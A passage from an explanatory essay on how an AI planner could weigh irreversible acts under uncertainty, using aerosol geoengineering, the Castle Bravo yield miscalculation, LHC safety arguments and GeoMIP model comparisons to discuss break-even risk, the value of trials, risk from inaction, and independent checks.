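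Critics also worry that the argument would forbid every action, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for it to do so, and that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on how society assesses risks such as those from AI, discusses a related objection known as Pascal's mugging: if tiny probabilities matter, anyone could block an action by claiming that it might cause a large enough disaster. It replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The same reply applies to the planner's 0.55%, which is also far from tiny.

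The risks of releasing an aerosol and of not releasing it, however, don't simply cancel. Either the release or unchecked warming could plausibly cause a disaster, so the planner has to estimate both risks.

### Castle Bravo

Nuclear scientists made an error of this kind in predicting the yield of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test that the United States conducted at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 megatons.

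The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Castle Bravo* (2017) describes the test's consequences. Radioactive debris fell over 7,000 square miles. On Rongelap Atoll, children played in the white, powdery debris and ate it, and the United States did not evacuate residents until two days after the test. Fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat 80 miles away and exposed all 23 crew members.

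The unexpected yield was one cause, and another was the decision by the commander and the scientific director to go ahead although the winds had increased the danger to inhabited islands. A wrong forecast can also defeat the precautions people base on it. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the LHC dispute, recounts that the explosion affected ships stationed outside the calculated danger zone. An AI planner would run the same risk if it used one world model both to predict an act's effects and to set the safety margin.

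In the usual explanation, the bomb's designers expected only the lithium-6 in its fuel to contribute much to the yield, but the lithium-7 also reacted and greatly increased it. Ord and colleagues use this account as an example of a model that was too narrow even though scientists understood the underlying theory.

Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, show that this explanation is false. Using modern Los Alamos codes, they found that lithium-7 contributed little to the yield. A colleague at Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, got similar results with that laboratory's own codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect other weaknesses in the original calculations, perhaps in how they represented materials under extreme conditions, but think the real cause may never be fully understood.

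Whatever the cause, the forecast was less than half the actual yield. A later test in the series, Castle Romeo, yielded 11 megatons, about three times the prediction. The new calculations also suggest that adding lithium-7 to the 1954 model would not have corrected the forecast. The agreement between internal Los Alamos documents and popular histories on the lithium story did not make it true.

### What the aerosol models agree on

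In the Geoengineering Model Intercomparison Project (GeoMIP), modelling centres simulate the same methods of reflecting sunlight and compare the results. Visioni, Robock and colleagues (2026) summarise the findings from 25 years of this work in *The Geoengineering Model Intercomparison Project (GeoMIP) contribution to CMIP7*. No method would simply return the climate to its earlier state. Steady, fairly uniform cooling could still reduce major climate risks, although not equally in every region. The models also show side effects, such as changes in atmospheric composition.

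The models agree less about amounts. Gruener writes that they differ by roughly a factor of two on how much a given release would cool the planet, and that about 40% of this disagreement comes from how particles form and grow. The models also differ on where the cooling would occur. In simulations of equal releases at 30 degrees north and south, the American model CESM2 cooled the Northern Hemisphere too much, while a British and a Japanese model left the Arctic too warm.

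Four models agreed closely that releasing the aerosol at 60 degrees and a lower altitude would require 1.56 to 1.76 times as much sulfur as releasing it at 30 degrees to reach the same global temperature. One possible reason for the close agreement is that an error affecting both amounts by the same proportion cancels out in their ratio. The agreement is therefore better evidence about which method needs less sulfur than about how much either would need.

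Some models would share input data as well as their builders' assumptions. Models that cannot simulate how stratospheric particles grow and spread can still take part in GeoMIP by using a scaled version of the aerosol layer from another model, such as CESM2-WACCM6. These models can disagree about how the climate responds to that layer, but any mistake in it will affect them all. Reflective proposes adding up to ten models to GeoMIP, all of which include at least some of these particle processes.

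Visioni and colleagues also warn that many assessments may rely too heavily on one or a few models. Some models are too coarse to represent regional climate well, and some omit key processes, particularly in ecology. Many studies assume a uniform, constant release, although a real one might be interrupted or uneven. Researchers will also use the new simulations to train emulators (fast approximations of climate models), and these emulators could inherit the same gaps.

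### The debate about small trials

More simulation cannot settle all of these questions, so some researchers want to test parts of the method outdoors. In September 2026, Gruener proposed a programme modelled on clinical trials, in which researchers learn what they can at one scale before moving to the next. The first outdoor phase would release about 10 tonnes of sulfur dioxide in total to observe how particles form and grow. For comparison, GeoMIP's preparatory simulations model the release of 12 million tonnes a year.

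The second phase, which tests how the particles spread, would use a larger, sustained release. Only the third phase would deliberately cool the planet, slowly at first and with continuous monitoring. Gruener estimates that making an informed decision about whether to begin that phase would take at least ten years and $370 million.

Scientists disagree about whether to pursue solar geoengineering at all. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports that more than 250 people met in Reykjavik in October 2026 to discuss intervening in the climate, and that the field remains deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. A few years before the meeting, hundreds of researchers had signed an agreement calling for an end to public funding of solar geoengineering research.

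### What waiting is worth

A planner may be unable to undo an act, but if it waits, it can still act later. Waiting is valuable when the planner could learn something in the meantime that would change its decision.

Consider again the plan with a 0.55% risk and a possible loss of 1,000 times its benefit *B*. If the planner acts now, the average result is

0.9945 × B − 0.0055 × 1,000B ≈ −4.5B

Now suppose a harmless trial would expose nine out of ten harmful plans and never reject a safe one, but the delay would cost a fifth of the benefit. If the planner acts only when the plan passes, the average result is

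0.9945 × 0.8B − 0.00055 × 1,000B ≈ 0.25B

Testing first is therefore better than acting now or never acting, as long as the delay reduces the benefit by less than about 45%. The delay is worthwhile only because the planner learns from the trial. But if the trial exposed only half of the harmful plans, a plan that passed would still carry a risk of about 0.28%, and the planner should not act on it.

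Small steps have a similar advantage because the planner can stop after each one. But stopping may become harder over time. If people used aerosol to offset decades of warming and then stopped suddenly, much of that warming would return quickly. GeoMIP's new experiments include a simulation that begins releasing aerosol in 2035, stops abruptly at the end of 2084, and follows the climate for at least 15 more years. A planner that counts on being able to stop should therefore include the harm from stopping in its forecast.

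### When doing nothing is also dangerous

The simple break-even rule assumes that abstaining is safe. Suppose instead that abstaining carries a probability *r* of a disaster as bad as the one the act might cause, and that acting would remove this risk. Acting is then better on average when

p < (B + r × L) / (B + L)

If the possible loss is 1,000 times the benefit, a 1% risk from inaction raises the break-even risk of acting from 0.1% to 1.1%. A planner that still required a risk below 0.1% would refuse an act that nearly halves the chance of disaster.

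The same figures show how danger from inaction affects the value of testing first. The results below are averages, in multiples of *B*.

| Choice | Inaction is safe | 1% risk from inaction, a tenth of it during the trial | 1% risk from inaction, half of it during the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | −4.5 | −4.5 | −4.5 |
| Test first | 0.25 | −0.8 | −4.8 |
| Never act | 0 | −10 | −10 |

Even a serious risk from inaction doesn't necessarily justify acting at once. Testing first is still the best choice if most of the danger would come after the trial, but it becomes the wrong choice if about half would come before the trial ended.

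Supporters of aerosol research make this kind of case. Heatmap News reports that the United Nations now considers it out of reach to limit warming to 1.5 degrees. Joshua Elliott, whose initiative organised the Reykjavik meeting, told the outlet that the world has passed every reasonable point at which the existing approach could still lead to a safe and fair future. Gruener argues that aerosol injection may be one of very few ways to cool the planet fast enough to affect climate risks in the next few decades, but that people should not casually dismiss or embrace it.

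The probabilities in such a comparison are rough guesses. *Big Bang, Low Bar* rightly argues that people must rely on rough estimates when they have to choose and doing nothing is only one of the options. But the planner should be as suspicious of the estimate of *r* as of the estimate of *p*. If both come from the same world model, one flaw could make inaction look too dangerous and the release look too safe. An aerosol release would remove only part of the danger from climate change, and the planner should also compare it with other options, such as faster cuts in emissions.

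### What could justify more trust

If adding members to the ensemble cannot reduce the risk, the planner needs evidence from outside it. Five kinds of check could provide that evidence, and each can expose different shared errors.

| Check | Shared errors it can expose | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A record on similar cases | Any error that also affected those cases, even if nobody knows its cause | Errors that appear only in new conditions |
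| Models built on different principles | Faults in one design's code or approximations | Gaps in everyone's knowledge, and mistakes in borrowed inputs |
| A deliberate search for failure | Scenarios and processes that the planner left out | Dangers that nobody thinks of |
| Staged trials with stopping rules | Unknown errors that appear early and on a small scale | Slow effects, and effects that appear only at full scale |
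| Outside review | Mistakes in calculation, biased criteria and unreported failures | Beliefs that the reviewers share |

Volcanic eruptions provide the closest record for aerosol injection, but an eruption such as Mount Pinatubo's in 1991 releases its sulfur in one burst. GeoMIP asks some modelling centres to compare a single large injection with the same amount spread over each year. The comparison could show how far the evidence from eruptions applies to a sustained release, although it relies on the models.

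Ord and colleagues distinguish errors of calculation, model and theory, which helps explain why comparing models built on different principles can reveal some errors and not others. A second team that repeats a calculation can find a mistake such as the confusion of units that destroyed a NASA Mars probe in 1999. A different model can reveal a poor approximation. But in the 19th century, Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to estimate that the planet was only 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody knew then about radioactivity, which produces additional heat, so a second model of the cooling Earth from that period would have left out that heat too.

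A second argument based on different evidence can protect against an error in the theory behind the first. One safety analysis of the LHC argued that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. In case that was wrong, it also argued from the long lives of very dense stars, which cosmic rays would have destroyed if such black holes were dangerous. A mistake in the theory of evaporation would not undermine the argument from the stars.

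Ord and colleagues suggest using two teams to search for failures. A "blue" team assesses the risk objectively, a "red" team tries to show that the danger is real, and each then criticises the other's work. The red team must be free to change the model. If the planner's world model keeps dry soil too wet, searching millions of its rollouts won't reveal a famine caused by drying soil, but a soil scientist who asks what happens when the water runs out might find it.

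Of the five checks, only staged trials test the proposed act itself, though on a smaller scale. Reflective expects its first outdoor phase to reduce uncertainty about the amount of cooling by about 25%, and the second to bring the total reduction to about 66%. But the releases in both phases would be too small to show how full-scale cooling would affect the monsoon.

The stopping rules matter because people who have spent years on a project may read an unclear result as a success. In Gruener's plan, a programme that fails the criteria between phases must repeat the work or stop, and independent stakeholders should agree on the criteria before the next phase begins. Limiting the number of repeats would also help, since a flawed plan may pass by chance if it gets enough attempts, as it may with repeated tests on a held-out model.

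Independent reviewers can enforce such limits and find mistakes that insiders miss, though perhaps not in time. The collider in New York State had run for five years before anyone noticed the gap in its safety argument.

Combining checks helps most when they miss different things. Suppose two checks each miss 40% of harmful plans and never reject a safe one. If their misses are independent, a plan that passes both has a risk of about 0.09%, down from 0.55% and just below the break-even risk of 0.1%. If both miss the same 40%, the risk is still 0.22%. For example, a second climate model and a review by other climate modellers might both fail to reveal that real soil dries out sooner than the models assume. It would be better to combine either check with measurements from weather stations, which revealed the climate models' error about humidity in dry regions.
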